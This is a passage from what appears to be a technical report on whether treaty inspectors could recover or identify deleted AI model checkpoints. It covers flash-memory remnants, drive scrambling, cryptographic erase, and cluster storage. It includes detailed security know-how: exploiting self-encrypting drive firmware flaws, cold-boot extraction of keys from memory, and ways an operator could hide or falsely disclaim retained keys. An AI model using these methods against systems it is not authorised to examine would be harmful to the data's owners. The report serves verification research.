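| Buddhanoy: Micron 176-layer charge-trap, one-bit mode, new | Block erased | 76.5% | 1 in 73 |
| Buddhanoy: YMTC 64-layer charge-trap, one-bit mode, new | Block erased | 62.4% | 1 in 1,900 |
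| Buddhanoy: Micron 64-layer floating-gate, one-bit mode, worn | Block erased | 70.6% | 1 in 260 |
| Buddhanoy: Micron 96-layer floating-gate, one-bit mode, worn | Block erased | 67.3% | 1 in 560 |
| Buddhanoy: 64-layer floating-gate, two-bit mode, worn | Block erased | about 65%, on one of the two pages | 1 in 990 |

Buddhanoy's best figure is about 80%, from a 176-layer chip baked for 13 hours at 120 °C before the erase. The dissertation treats half an hour at that temperature as equal to about nine months at room temperature, so 13 hours would represent about 18 years of storage, far longer than anyone is likely to keep a checkpoint before deleting it.

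A more realistic test left the data on a similar chip for four days at 25 °C. Buddhanoy then recovered about 70% of the bits. A completely black page would have matched 54%, because the test picture contained more 0s than 1s. Faint traces appeared after only about three hours of storage. A final checkpoint that sat on a drive for weeks might therefore leave a measurable trace, but one that the software replaced within the hour probably would not.

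The trace also has to survive reuse of the drive. In worn floating-gate chips, the share of correct bits fell from about 65% to 56% after three rounds of erasing and writing random data, and the picture was no longer visible. Charge-trap chips lost their traces sooner. On a busy drive, only the small pool of blocks waiting for new data would be worth examining. A better candidate would be a drive that the operator had wiped with a block-erase command and then stopped using, since every block would be erased but not yet reused.

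Recovered pictures overstate how well recovery would work for weights, because a viewer can recognize a face or a car with a quarter of the pixels wrong. When Buddhanoy tried a text file, only some of the characters were readable. At 80% accuracy, a fifth of the weights would have the wrong sign, and only about one in 36 would be completely correct. Ordinary error correction could not repair this, because it is designed for error rates of around 1%. The accuracy reported so far is too low to recover usable weights.

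Identifying a fragment looks much more realistic. A 16 KB page contains 131,072 bits, so a reading with 70% accuracy would match the correct page of a reference copy on about 91,750 of them. An unrelated page would match on about 65,500 bits, or somewhat more because most weights are similar in size and share some bits. The gap is so large that software could compare the reading with every page of the suspect model, so inspectors would not need to know in advance which part of the model the reading came from.

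That calculation assumes much easier conditions than those in a working data-center drive. Both studies used bare chips without a drive controller, and the researchers knew which page held the data. They also assumed the data was not encrypted. Buddhanoy tested cells storing at most two bits and left three-bit and four-bit cells, which many large drives use, to future work. Some drives run part of their flash in one-bit mode as a fast buffer, but data usually passes through it quickly and would have little time to leave a trace.

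Encryption inside the drive would be a serious obstacle even for inspectors who had the key. The usual method encrypts data in groups of 128 bits, and a single wrong bit makes the whole group decrypt incorrectly. If inspectors read each bit with 80% accuracy, the chance of getting all 128 right is less than one in a trillion. Inspectors with both the key and a reference copy could instead encrypt the reference as the drive would have done and compare the result with the noisy reading.

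### Scrambled data

Even unencrypted flash rarely contains a plain copy of the file. Long runs of identical bits make cells interfere with one another, so the drive scrambles the data by combining it with a pseudo-random sequence before writing it. Scrambling gives far less protection than encryption, but an examiner with a raw chip image still has to undo it.

Some chips scramble data themselves. In *Descrambling the Scrambler* (2026), Buddhanoy, Rahman and colleagues describe a way to extract the scrambling sequence from them. They write a pattern to a page, then write its exact opposite to the same page without erasing in between. Since writing can only add charge, every cell ends up charged, and the stored page is all 0s. When the chip reads the page, it automatically unscrambles those 0s by combining them with the scrambling sequence. Combining the sequence with 0s leaves it unchanged,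 so the chip outputs the sequence itself.

The sequences consist of pieces 16 to 64 bytes long, each repeated several times before the next begins. Some bits read from two-bit cells were wrong, but the researchers could correct them by majority vote across the repetitions. Buddhanoy's dissertation lists six part numbers, all for chips that store one or two bits per cell. Each page in a block had its own sequence, but the set of sequences was the same in every block and in every chip with the same part number. An inspector could therefore buy a chip with the same part number and extract the sequences from it, without writing to the evidence.

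This solves only part of the problem for a complete drive. Buddhanoy says that most raw chips have no scrambler, because manufacturers leave scrambling to the controller. The examiner would need to work out the controller's method, and the dissertation cites one earlier success, on drives with the Barefoot controller. The controller also decides how to divide data among the chips and where to put the error-correcting codes. An inspector could learn all of this in an afternoon with the drive maker's help, but could otherwise need a separate research project for each new model.

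The dissertation also shows how to determine which bits each voltage level represents, since this varies by manufacturer. The method works on chips that store two, three or four bits per cell. An examiner looking for traces in the denser cells will need it, although an ordinary read command converts the levels to bits automatically.

### How long remnants last without power

Garbage collection stops when a drive loses power. The main threat to any remaining deleted data is then charge slowly leaking from the cells. Turning the drive back on can restart garbage collection, so inspectors who seize a drive should decide how they will read it before they power it on.

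Charge escapes mostly through defects in the insulating oxide, and every cycle of writing and erasing creates more of them. In charge-trap chips it also drifts sideways into neighboring parts of the layer. Heat speeds up both processes. Engineers estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which says that storage at temperature T₂ ages a chip faster than storage at T₁ by a factor of

exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

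where the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the process depends on heat. Buddhanoy uses 1 electronvolt for E. With that value, a year at 25 °C causes about as much charge loss as the following periods at other temperatures:

| Storage temperature | Time equivalent to one year at 25 °C |
|---|---|
| 10 °C | 8 years |
| 25 °C | 1 year |
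| 40 °C | 8 weeks |
| 55 °C | 10 days |

These are rough figures, since several kinds of leakage happen at once and respond differently to heat.

The industry's qualification standard requires a data-center drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for at least three months without power at 40 °C. A consumer drive must do so for a year at 30 °C. By the Arrhenius estimate, three months at 40 °C corresponds to about 19 months at 25 °C. A drive with little wear should keep its data considerably longer, so inspectors who find one that has been on a shelf for a year have no reason to assume that its contents have faded.

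Cells with more levels have less room for error. A one-bit cell can lose a good deal of charge before it crosses the single boundary between 0 and 1, and Hasan and Ray say such cells still read correctly if stored for less than one or two years. A four-bit cell has sixteen levels in about the same voltage range, so a much smaller loss can push it into the next level. With equal wear and temperature, one-bit data should therefore last longest and four-bit data the shortest, though neither Hasan and Ray nor Buddhanoy measured shelf life for the denser types.

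The data degrades gradually. When errors exceed what the drive can correct, it reports a read failure, and an inspector using the host interface gets nothing from that page. But most of the bits may still be right, and an examiner reading the chip directly can recover some of the others by lowering the reference voltage to match the falling charge. If 5% of the bits were still wrong, about 44% of 16-bit weights would be completely correct, and the page would match a reference copy on 95% of its bits. An examiner could therefore use a remnant to identify a model long after the drive had stopped returning the data. Keeping a seized drive at 10 °C instead of 25 °C would make the remnant last about eight times as long.

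## Encrypted drives and the destruction of keys

In the flash experiments, researchers recovered old pictures because nobody had encrypted them. An encryption key is usually 32 bytes long, so an operator can destroy it far faster than the checkpoint it protects. Inspectors would then have to search for a surviving copy of the key, which may never have been on the drive.

### The chain of keys

A self-encrypting drive has a dedicated circuit that encrypts data when writing it to the flash cells or platters and decrypts it when reading it back. The circuit normally uses AES, the most common encryption standard, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. The drive generates a random encryption key, called the media key, and should never release it.

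The drive encrypts the media key with a second key, the wrapping key, because anyone who had the drive could look for a media key stored in plain form. At startup, the computer sends the drive a password or some other secret. The drive calculates the wrapping key from this secret and uses it to decrypt the media key, which then stays in the drive's working memory until the power goes off.

Self-encrypting drives encrypt everything even if the owner never sets a password, as Meijer and van Gastel explain in *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), their study of nine commercial drives. Without a password, the drive keeps the media key unprotected and behaves like an ordinary drive. An inspector therefore can't tell from a "self-encrypting" label whether the data is locked.

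The chain lets the owner change the password by re-encrypting only the media key, not terabytes of data. The owner can also sanitize the whole drive by destroying the media key, or the wrapping key that protects it, a method known as cryptographic erase. In their public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard write that this typically takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 20 TB hard drive once takes about 22 hours. A large cluster has thousands of drives, each with its own media key, but the operator can send the erase command to all of them at once. If one central key protects all the others, destroying it makes petabytes of data unreadable.

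Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted data in place, so chip-level reading still works but recovers only ciphertext. Storage encryption commonly uses AES in XTS mode, which makes the ciphertext depend on the data's address. Identical weights at two addresses therefore produce unrelated ciphertext, and an examiner who finds the key also needs to know which address each remnant came from.

XTS does leak a little information when a drive writes to the same address twice under the same key, because any 16-byte group that did not change has the same ciphertext both times. Meijer and van Gastel used this to work out which parts of an encrypted settings file had changed. The same comparison might show that some layers of a checkpoint stayed fixed between two saves, but not what was in them.

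### The cost of guessing

A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose a billion machines could each try 10¹⁸ keys per second, which is as many keys as a leading supercomputer performs arithmetic operations. On average they would find the key after trying half the values:

(0.5 × 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) / (10⁹ × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁹ seconds, or about 2 × 10⁴² years.

A 128-bit key would take the same machines about 5,400 years. A large quantum computer could search for a 256-bit key in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, but it would have to perform most of them one after another. At a billion steps per second, the search would take around 10²² years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

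Passwords are much easier to guess than encryption keys. Eight random lowercase letters have 209 billion combinations, and a machine testing a million per second would need about 29 hours on average to find the right one. But the examiner first has to get the encrypted media key out of the drive, and after a successful cryptographic erase there is no key left for the password to unlock. A cluster's storage software would also normally use long random secrets instead of memorable passwords.

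Inspectors should therefore assume they cannot break the encryption itself and look for mistakes in how the operator or the drive maker handled the keys.

### NIST's conditions as a search list

NIST's guidance gives the conditions under which owners can rely on cryptographic erase. An inspector can use the same conditions to look for data or keys that survived. The table follows Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, except for the last row, which comes from BitRaser's summary of the final text. BitRaser sells erasure software.

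| Condition for relying on cryptographic erase | Question for the inspector |
|---|---|
| The owner encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it | Did the cluster save any checkpoints before someone turned on encryption? |
| The owner sanitized every copy of the key, or the wrapping keys that protect it | Did the drive leave an old copy in its spare flash? |
| No backup or escrowed key exists, or the owner is highly confident about how others stored it | Which servers, backup archives, companies or employees had a copy? |
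| Any encryption software kept its keys protected | Did the software write a key to the host's own drive? |
| The encryption has a strength of at least 128 bits | Did the operator use an old cipher or a short password? |

The timing of encryption matters most on drives without built-in encryption. If an administrator installs encryption software partway through a training run, the software may encrypt every current file, but flash drives can keep earlier unencrypted versions in blocks that the computer cannot address. Destroying the key later does not affect those versions. Inspectors could compare the date when encryption began with the date when the drive entered service.

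Escrow means giving a copy of a key to someone else for safekeeping. Any company that has spent months training a model has a strong reason to do this, because losing the only key would mean losing the model. The draft advises owners not to trust cryptographic erase on devices with backed-up or escrowed keys unless they know how and where others managed those keys. An operator that guarded carefully against accidental loss has probably left inspectors more places to look.

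The final text covers externally managed keys in more detail. In its announcement, NIST (2025) lists guidelines on more types of key, on how to destroy them, and on when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". A cluster's operator could therefore follow the guidance and still depend on a key held in another building or country.

### Flaws in real drives

Encryption protects a checkpoint only if the drive needs the password to obtain the media key. Meijer and van Gastel checked whether drives from three manufacturers met this condition by reverse-engineering their firmware. Together, these manufacturers produced roughly 60% of the flash drives sold between 2014 and 2018. Meijer and van Gastel assumed that they had a switched-off drive and that its owner would not give them the password, as would be the case for inspectors facing a hostile operator.

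| Drive | What failed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | The drive checked the password but did not use it to unlock the media key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | The drive also stored the key to all protected data under a password of all zeros | Compromised |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | The password had no mathematical connection to the media key | Compromised |
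| SanDisk X600 | In most configurations, a copy of the main key needed no password | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | The media key depended on the password in some security modes but not in others | Depends |
| Samsung 950 PRO | It had the same weak mode, but few owners were likely to use it | Probably safe |

The MX100 already had everything it needed to decrypt its data without the password. The firmware only compared the password with a stored value and opened the drive if they matched, so anyone who could change the running firmware could skip the comparison. The researchers confirmed that the T5 didn't need the password for decryption either, but they did not build a complete attack on it.

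None of the flaws was in AES, and the drives' random keys appeared sound. Meijer and van Gastel mainly blame the standards. The older standard covered only access control and did not require encryption. The newer one, Opal, requires encryption but also many other features, such as multiple passwords for multiple regions of a drive. Its publishers provided no reference design, so every manufacturer had to create its own scheme. Compliance tests did not catch the problems because they check only how the drive responds to commands.

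The most relevant finding for inspectors is that a deleted key could survive on the 840 EVO. The drive stored its key data in flash subject to wear leveling, so saving a new version could leave the old one elsewhere on the chips. After setting a password on one drive, Meijer and van Gastel recovered an older, unprotected copy of its media key. The old copy survived in about one update out of 20, and roughly a week of ordinary office use could overwrite it.

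Suppose a cluster had 1,000 drives with this weakness and its operator replaced all their media keys at once. If an erase left old keys behind as often as a password change did, which the researchers did not test, about 50 drives would still hold an old key. If the encrypted data was also still on the chips, inspectors who arrived in time could decrypt about 5% of a checkpoint spread evenly across the cluster, or about 700 GB of the 14 TB example. That would not be enough to run the model, but it would include plenty of fragments to identify it.

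Newer drives may not offer this chance. Samsung told the researchers that, from the 850 EVO onward, it stored the key data at a fixed physical address. SanDisk's X600 moved its key file around, but when it removed the copy that needed no password, it immediately erased the older versions too. Earlier versions survived an ordinary password change, but they were useful only to someone who knew the old password.

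These were consumer and office drives, and only the 950 PRO used the NVMe interface common in data centers. The US vulnerability-coordination center CERT/CC lists Western Digital, which owned SanDisk at the time of the study, as affected. It also quotes Seagate as saying that its certified self-encrypting drives, including those for large organizations, had protections against the threats in the study. An inspector could not assume that a particular server drive had any of these flaws. A government that wanted to be able to exploit such flaws would have to buy the same models and examine their firmware well before an inspection.

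Encrypting the data in software before it reaches the drive would also defeat this approach, because breaking the drive's own encryption would then reveal only more ciphertext. Windows once turned off its own disk encryption, BitLocker, by default when a drive could encrypt data itself, so a flaw in the drive exposed all the data. Microsoft has since changed that default.

### Who holds the key

Inspectors need to know where the key is before they decide what to seize. There are four common arrangements, and a cluster may combine several.

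| Where the key is kept | Where a copy may be when the power is off | Best chance for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the drive | The drive's own flash, usually wrapped | The password, the manufacturer's help or a design flaw |
| In the host's software | The host's boot drive or a separate key server | The passphrase, or the memory of a running host |
| In a cloud key service | The provider's servers and backups | The provider's cooperation before it deletes the key |
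| In a hardware security module | The module, and often a backup module | The staff whose approval the module requires |

Encryption software usually leaves inspectors the most places to look for keys. The host needs the key to read its files, so the key has to be in memory while the machine runs. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that such software typically also stores keys in the file system or elsewhere on the drive. They recommend combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the owner is confident of destroying every copy of the key.

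With a cloud key service, the provider keeps a main key and uses it to unlock other keys when the customer's servers request them. Inspectors can therefore approach a third party, whose logs may show when the operator last used a key or asked to delete it. Some providers also delay deletion in case the customer has made a mistake. Amazon's service, for example, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting keys that it generates. Inspectors who learned of a deletion request during the delay might persuade the provider to cancel it. A key service would help inspectors much less if the company under suspicion ran it, as a large cloud company probably would.

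A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not export them unencrypted. Many modules erase their keys if someone tries to open them, so seizing one without the right credentials could destroy the evidence. However, organizations commonly keep backup modules because they could otherwise lose all their data if one failed.

Some drives receive their media keys from outside instead of managing them. The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the Opal standard, also publishes Key Per I/O, which lets a computer choose a different key for each read or write. One drive may then hold data encrypted under many keys, some known only to a particular customer, so a data center's owner could cooperate fully with inspectors and still be unable to decrypt that customer's checkpoint.

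### Running machines and dead ones

While a cluster is running, its storage is already unlocked, so inspectors with administrator access can copy the files as ordinary data, however the drives are encrypted. Inspectors without that access could look for the keys, which are still in the machines' memory.

J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton University showed in 2008 that working memory chips kept their contents for several seconds after losing power at room temperature, even outside the computer. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C with a can of compressed air, less than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power.

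The key can still be recovered if a few bits are wrong. AES software expands a 256-bit key into 240 bytes of related values before using it, and usually keeps them all in memory. A search program can use the relationships between these values to find the key and correct errors. This is harder on newer servers because many processors can encrypt their memory with a key that disappears when the power goes off, so an inspector who relied on cold memory chips could easily lose the only key to the drive.

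Data on a self-encrypting drive can still be recoverable while the computer is running or asleep. Meijer and van Gastel point out that the drive's controller keeps the media key in its own memory, and the host often keeps the unlocking secret so that it can wake the drive after sleep. They also cite a demonstration in which researchers moved a running drive to another computer without cutting its power, and the drive stayed unlocked.

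The two researchers also checked whether the 850 EVO saved its keys to flash when it entered a low-power sleep mode, which would have left a permanent copy. They found that the drive kept the keys in powered memory, so a complete loss of power erased them. Another drive model might handle sleep differently.

Cutting the power is therefore risky. It stops garbage collection and preserves deleted pages on a flash drive, but it may also destroy the only accessible key to those pages. Leaving the machines on preserves the key, but the drives continue to erase the deleted pages. A sensible compromise would be to stop all writing, copy the files that are still readable and record any keys in memory before cutting the power. This would take planning and the operator's cooperation, or at least physical control of the site.

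The type of encryption also affects what inspectors could do afterward. If the host's software encrypted the data, a key from the host's memory could decrypt remnants that inspectors later read from the chips. If the drive encrypted the data, the host never had the media key, so inspectors would have to extract it from the drive's controller and would probably need the manufacturer's help.

### Why nobody can prove that a key is gone

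An operator might claim to have complied with an agreement by destroying the key to a forbidden model. Inspectors could confirm that the drives no longer returned the data, but the same would be true if the operator had locked the drives and kept the key. A 256-bit key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters, and copying it leaves no mark on the original. If the ciphertext survives, anyone with a copy of the key can recover the model.

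An operator could also falsely claim that it had routinely destroyed a key long before the inspectors asked for it. A log entry might support the claim, but the operator may control the log. In both cases the inspectors would need to show that no copy of the key exists anywhere, which they cannot do by examining a drive.

Even confirming that a drive destroyed its own copy of the key is difficult. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erase leaves the data untouched, so the owner must rely on the quality of the design and on following the right steps. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with the encrypted drive in their tests.

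Cloud companies have the same doubts about their own drives. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, these companies destroy old drives by default because they do not generally consider features such as cryptographic erase trustworthy enough. A foreign inspector has even less reason to rely on cryptographic erase than these companies, which have full access to their drives and contracts with the manufacturers.

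### What L.O.C.K. would change

The CHIPS Alliance's remarks come from the specification for L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), a design meant to make cryptographic erase trustworthy enough for drives to be reused. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. When the CHIPS Alliance announced a related chip design, it credited Microsoft, working with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

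L.O.C.K. keeps the media keys away from the drive's ordinary firmware, where Meijer and van Gastel found most of the flaws they reported. A separate block of hardware and software creates the keys and passes them directly to the encryption circuit. The drive's firmware can request that a key be loaded but cannot read it.

Every media key also depends on the drive's two "epoch keys." The drive keeps the soft epoch key in rewritable storage such as flash. It derives the hard epoch key partly from a random number stored in fuses, tiny components that it can change only once. It destroys that number by blowing every fuse that holds it. Losing either epoch key makes all the encrypted data on the drive unreadable, even if someone outside has kept the password or supplied the original key. Wear leveling could still leave an old copy of the soft epoch key in flash, but it does not affect the fuses.

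The specification allows 4 to 16 of these fuse slots, so an owner can perform a hard erase only that many times. After the last one, the owner can permanently switch the drive to a mode in which it still works but no longer supports hard erases.

The most useful addition for inspectors is a signed report. An inspector would send the drive a fresh random number, and the drive would return a report containing that number, the state of both epoch keys and how many hard erases remain. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. If the remaining count fell from seven to six between two visits, the inspectors would know that someone had performed a hard erase.

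The report is weaker evidence for the soft key because the drive's ordinary firmware produces that part of it. An operator could also destroy the soft key and create a new one without lowering the count. Even an accurate report would show only that this drive had lost its key, not what data was lost or whether the operator had first copied it elsewhere.

L.O.C.K. would make recovery harder. Its designers assume an attacker with the abilities of a nation-state who can steal a drive, take it apart and run any firmware on it. Inspectors trying to recover a hidden checkpoint are technically in the same position as that attacker. If the design works, they will no longer find the old key copies and password flaws that might have helped them with earlier drives.

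L.O.C.K. can require secrets from several parties before it unlocks a media key, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) sets out a standard for this kind of shared control. If the parties to an agreement arranged it in advance, an inspectorate could hold one of the secrets, and nobody could reopen a sealed checkpoint without its approval. This would prevent secret use of the model, but it would not preserve the model as evidence, because the operator could still destroy an epoch key.

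Inspectors are unlikely to find L.O.C.K. on most existing drives. According to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to it in their plans for storage products. The Caliptra 2.1 chip design includes the hardware, but developers had not yet written the firmware for the key-management block when the specification came out in September 2025. Drive makers also have to build their own encryption circuits and connect them correctly, and under the specification each product is expected to undergo an independent security review.

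## How AI clusters store, spread and overwrite checkpoints

Tests on single drives leave out much of what happens to a checkpoint in an AI cluster. The training software copies it from one kind of storage to another, and the file system splits each copy over many drives. Routine deletion may remove only one of those copies. But the cluster also keeps writing new checkpoints, often in the space old ones occupied, so inspectors can find less with each further day of training.

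### The path of one checkpoint

A checkpoint starts in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the training. Sending it straight to shared storage would delay training, so the software usually copies it to the host machine's ordinary memory first, then to storage while training continues. In the tests *DataStates-LLM* describes, each GPU's piece of the checkpoint was 10 to 15 GB. Each machine reserved 80 GB of ordinary memory for its four GPUs, enough to hold about one version of their pieces.

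ByteDance's software also copies each piece of a checkpoint to the memory of a backup machine, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). It picks a backup from a different group because a fault can lead the system to remove a whole group of machines at once. Inspectors who arrived during a run could therefore look for a removed machine's piece in its backup's memory, but they would have to do so before the power went off and the copy was lost.

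The next copy is often on flash drives inside the training machines. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analyzed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs on storage made by VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. In one run, which trained a model of about 800 billion weights, a new checkpoint reached the shared storage every 40 minutes. VAST could not observe the training machines directly, but Lockwood infers that the software was saving more often than that to local flash and copying only some of the checkpoints to shared storage. This makes sense because most failures affect one GPU or network link and leave the machine's drives intact. If Lockwood is right, the local drives may hold the only copy of the last checkpoint before a shutdown.

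Some software saves only the changes between occasional full checkpoints. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the latest state by replaying a short series of changes on top of a full checkpoint. An inspector who recovered the changes without the full checkpoint could not run the model.

Shared storage may use flash, hard drives or both. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains that the engineers who trained the Apertus model on the Swiss supercomputer Alps stored checkpoints on hard drives. Checkpoints are large files written from start to finish, which hard drives handle well, and the engineers wanted to keep the flash free for other work. This choice would help inspectors, because a hard drive keeps deleted data until something overwrites it.

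ByteDance stores checkpoints on both flash and hard drives. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's main checkpoint store, a rewritten version of the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) that holds hundreds of petabytes. New checkpoints go to flash, where other teams download them for testing. After a set time, the system moves them to hard drives but keeps the same file path, so users don't notice. The flash drives may still hold remnants of the moved files.

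Many clusters also send checkpoints to an object store, a storage service that programs reach over a network. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes object stores as widely adopted for this purpose. The team that trained *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, used a scheduled job to copy completed checkpoints to Amazon S3. A cache between the GPUs and the object store may hold another copy. NVIDIA (2026) describes running its AIStore software as a cache near the GPUs, while the object store remains the main record.

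### Which checkpoints operators keep

Training software usually follows a rule for which checkpoints to keep. *RetainZ* (Chu and Yang, 2026) explains that the training frameworks Megatron and TorchTitan can keep a fixed number of recent checkpoints. With a limit of three, the software may delete checkpoint 17 once it has safely stored checkpoint 20. Operators can also mark some checkpoints as milestones and keep them much longer.

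*K2-Horizon* describes software that saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, but usually kept one every 5,000 steps. The largest model has 375 billion weights, and its main training took 450,000 steps, so the software would have saved about 1,800 checkpoints and kept about 90. At 12 bytes per weight, the cluster would have written about 8 PB and kept about 0.4 PB.

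Developers have reasons to keep more than the last few checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during the main training of its largest model, usually because training had gone wrong. In one smaller model, the longest rollback covered 22,124 steps. After a rollback, the software repeats the same step numbers, so two remnants labeled with the same step can contain different weights. The team also began the next stage of training from an average of four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart. Meta also averaged checkpoints, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

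ByteDance keeps the most checkpoints. Wan and colleagues write that "all checkpoint files must be preserved for traceability". An operator with this rule would have trouble explaining why one run's checkpoints were missing. Inspectors should therefore ask for the retention rule before the files, because missing milestone checkpoints are a much stronger sign of erasure than missing checkpoints that the software normally deletes.

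### Copies that routine deletion misses

The job that deletes old checkpoints usually works on one directory in one file system. A copy in an object store remains unless someone has set up a matching deletion rule there, and the job may also miss copies on the flash drives in the training machines.

Deleting a file may only move it to another directory. JuiceFS, a file system that often runs on top of object storage, moves deleted files to a trash folder by default and keeps their contents unchanged until a retention period ends. An inspector who arrived before then would get the intact file, and would learn when someone had deleted it because the trash has subfolders named after the hour of deletion.

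A snapshot, which is a read-only record of a file system at one moment, can preserve a file after someone deletes it. As long as the snapshot exists, the system treats the old data as still in use. An administrator who set up daily snapshots to protect against mistakes may have saved some checkpoints unintentionally.

Tape copies can also outlast the main copy. According to *The Cleaner Service* from dCache, a storage system used mainly by research laboratories, deleting a file's name does not immediately delete its data because a separate service removes the data at intervals. Removing tape copies requires another component, which is optional.

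Other teams also make copies of checkpoints. Over six months, ByteDance's platform rearranged checkpoints to fit a different number or layout of GPUs 19,844 times for evaluation and 13,080 times for a later stage of training. Each time, at least part of a model went to another set of machines. Before Wan and colleagues built their system, separate jobs rearranged the checkpoints and uploaded the results as new ones, so one model could be stored in several forms.

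ByteDance's software also logs each saving step to a remote database outside the checkpoint store. Each entry records how long the saving step took, the file path, the amount of data, the worker's number and the current training step. Deleting a checkpoint would not delete these entries. They contain no weights, but inspectors could use them to estimate the size of the model and reconstruct when the run took place, although the operator could have altered them.

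Whether inspectors can read these copies depends on who runs the storage. The largest cloud companies encrypt stored data by default, and Amazon S3 has done so for all new objects since January 2023. The provider normally manages the keys, so inspectors would need its help to read a copy stored there. Lustre, Ceph and HDFS, which many organizations run themselves, support encryption, but an administrator has to turn it on. A checkpoint may therefore be encrypted in the object store and unencrypted on the cluster, or the reverse. Destroying one key would not affect copies that are unencrypted or use a different key.

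### One file on many servers

Lustre, a parallel file system common on supercomputers, divides a file into equal pieces called stripes and writes them in turn to storage targets, each a drive or group of drives. A separate metadata server records which targets hold the file and in what order.

*Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) reports tests on Polaris, a supercomputer whose Lustre system has 100 PB of storage and 160 targets. The researchers set the stripe size to 64 MB and spread every file over all the targets. With those settings, the 2 TB weights file from the earlier example would be split into 31,250 stripes, and each target would hold about 195, or 12.5 GB.

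One stripe would contain 32 million weights, far more than inspectors need for an identifying fragment. Recovering a usable checkpoint is much harder, because each target holds only every 160th stripe. Without the metadata server's record, the targets could be in any of about 5 × 10²⁸⁴ orders. But Lustre labels each target's share with the file it belongs to and its place in the order, and its repair tool can use these labels to rebuild a lost layout when the data still exists. Nobody appears to have tested whether enough of the labels survive an ordinary deletion.

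In ByteDance's system, each worker writes three checkpoint files, one each for weights, optimizer state and other data, so training on 8,960 GPUs would produce about 27,000 files. One global metadata file records where each piece of the model is. It is tiny compared with the rest of the checkpoint, but losing it would make reassembly much harder even if every other file survived.

The pieces may also be mixed together on each drive. MLCommons simulates saving a trillion-weight model with 1,024 processes and notes that so many simultaneous writes interleave the data at the physical level. An examiner who found a long stretch of checkpoint data on one drive could not assume it all came from the same file.

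3FS, the file system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, divides files into chunks and keeps the file names and locations in a separate database. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster with 180 storage servers and 2,880 flash drives. The drives have about 44 PB of raw capacity, or 22 PB of usable space because the system keeps two copies of everything.

When someone deletes a file, 3FS queues the request. According to the blog post *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System*, it then removes the data from the storage servers before removing the directory entry. Inspectors who interrupt a deletion might therefore find a directory entry for a checkpoint whose data is already gone.

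Each storage server also keeps its own list of chunks, with their sizes, positions and checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a chunk's contents. If inspectors had a reference copy of the suspect model in the same file format, they could calculate its checksums and compare them with any old entries on the server. Several matches would be good evidence that the server had held the model, even if all the weights were gone. This method seems to be untested, but it is plausible because LevelDB, the database that stores these lists, does not immediately clear out deleted entries.

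### Spare copies and erasure coding

Drives fail often in large clusters, so their file systems store extra data. The simplest method is to keep two or three full copies. Erasure coding uses less space. The system might divide data into eight pieces and calculate two more, called parity pieces, so that any eight of the ten can rebuild the original. This adds 25% to the storage needed, compared with 100% for a second copy.

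Either method can help inspectors as well as the operator. The table shows the chance of fully recovering eight particular pieces of data if each stored piece has the same independent chance of surviving.

| Chance that each stored piece survives | One copy | Two copies | Eight data pieces plus two parity pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10% | 5.5% |
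| 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The extra data helps most when little is missing, such as when an operator has removed a few drives or wiped one server. After heavy overwriting, complete recovery is unrealistic even with the extra data. Inspectors can still identify a model from surviving data pieces, since the usual codes store them unchanged. A parity piece is calculated from the data pieces, so inspectors could match it only by running the same calculation on their reference copy.

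### What forensic researchers have rebuilt

HDFS has received the most attention from forensic researchers. It keeps all its file names and locations on a central server, the NameNode, and the data on many other machines. In an experiment presented as a poster at the forensics conference DFRWS (2020), researchers collected metadata files and audit logs from a running system. By matching modification times with log entries, they could work out which machines had received a file's blocks, even for files that had since been deleted.

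This would greatly help an inspector choose which of thousands of drives to remove and examine. The method recovers locations and part of the order of events, but not the file's contents, and it depends on the central server. In related work, searching the memory of Hadoop machines found traces of deleted files but did not show which machines had held the blocks. *DFS3*, another study of HDFS, also relies on metadata that the central server keeps for some time, and aims to automate the reconstruction.

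It is unclear how well these methods would work at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues rewrote HDFS in another programming language and changed how it handles metadata. Their software also uploads a large file as several smaller ones and joins them by changing only the metadata. Without the NameNode's records, inspectors would also lose the order of those parts.

Many organizations use Ceph, a storage system, as an object store. Its current storage format, BlueStore, writes directly to a drive without an ordinary file system. *Forensic Examination of Ceph*, a TROOPERS conference talk, says in its abstract that no specialized forensic tools existed for this format and that ordinary ones were of limited use, so the speaker's project included a new tool for examining the drives. Ceph should be easier to work with than Lustre in one respect. Its file system cuts files into small objects and puts each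 object's position in its name, so an examiner who recovered the names would also know the order.
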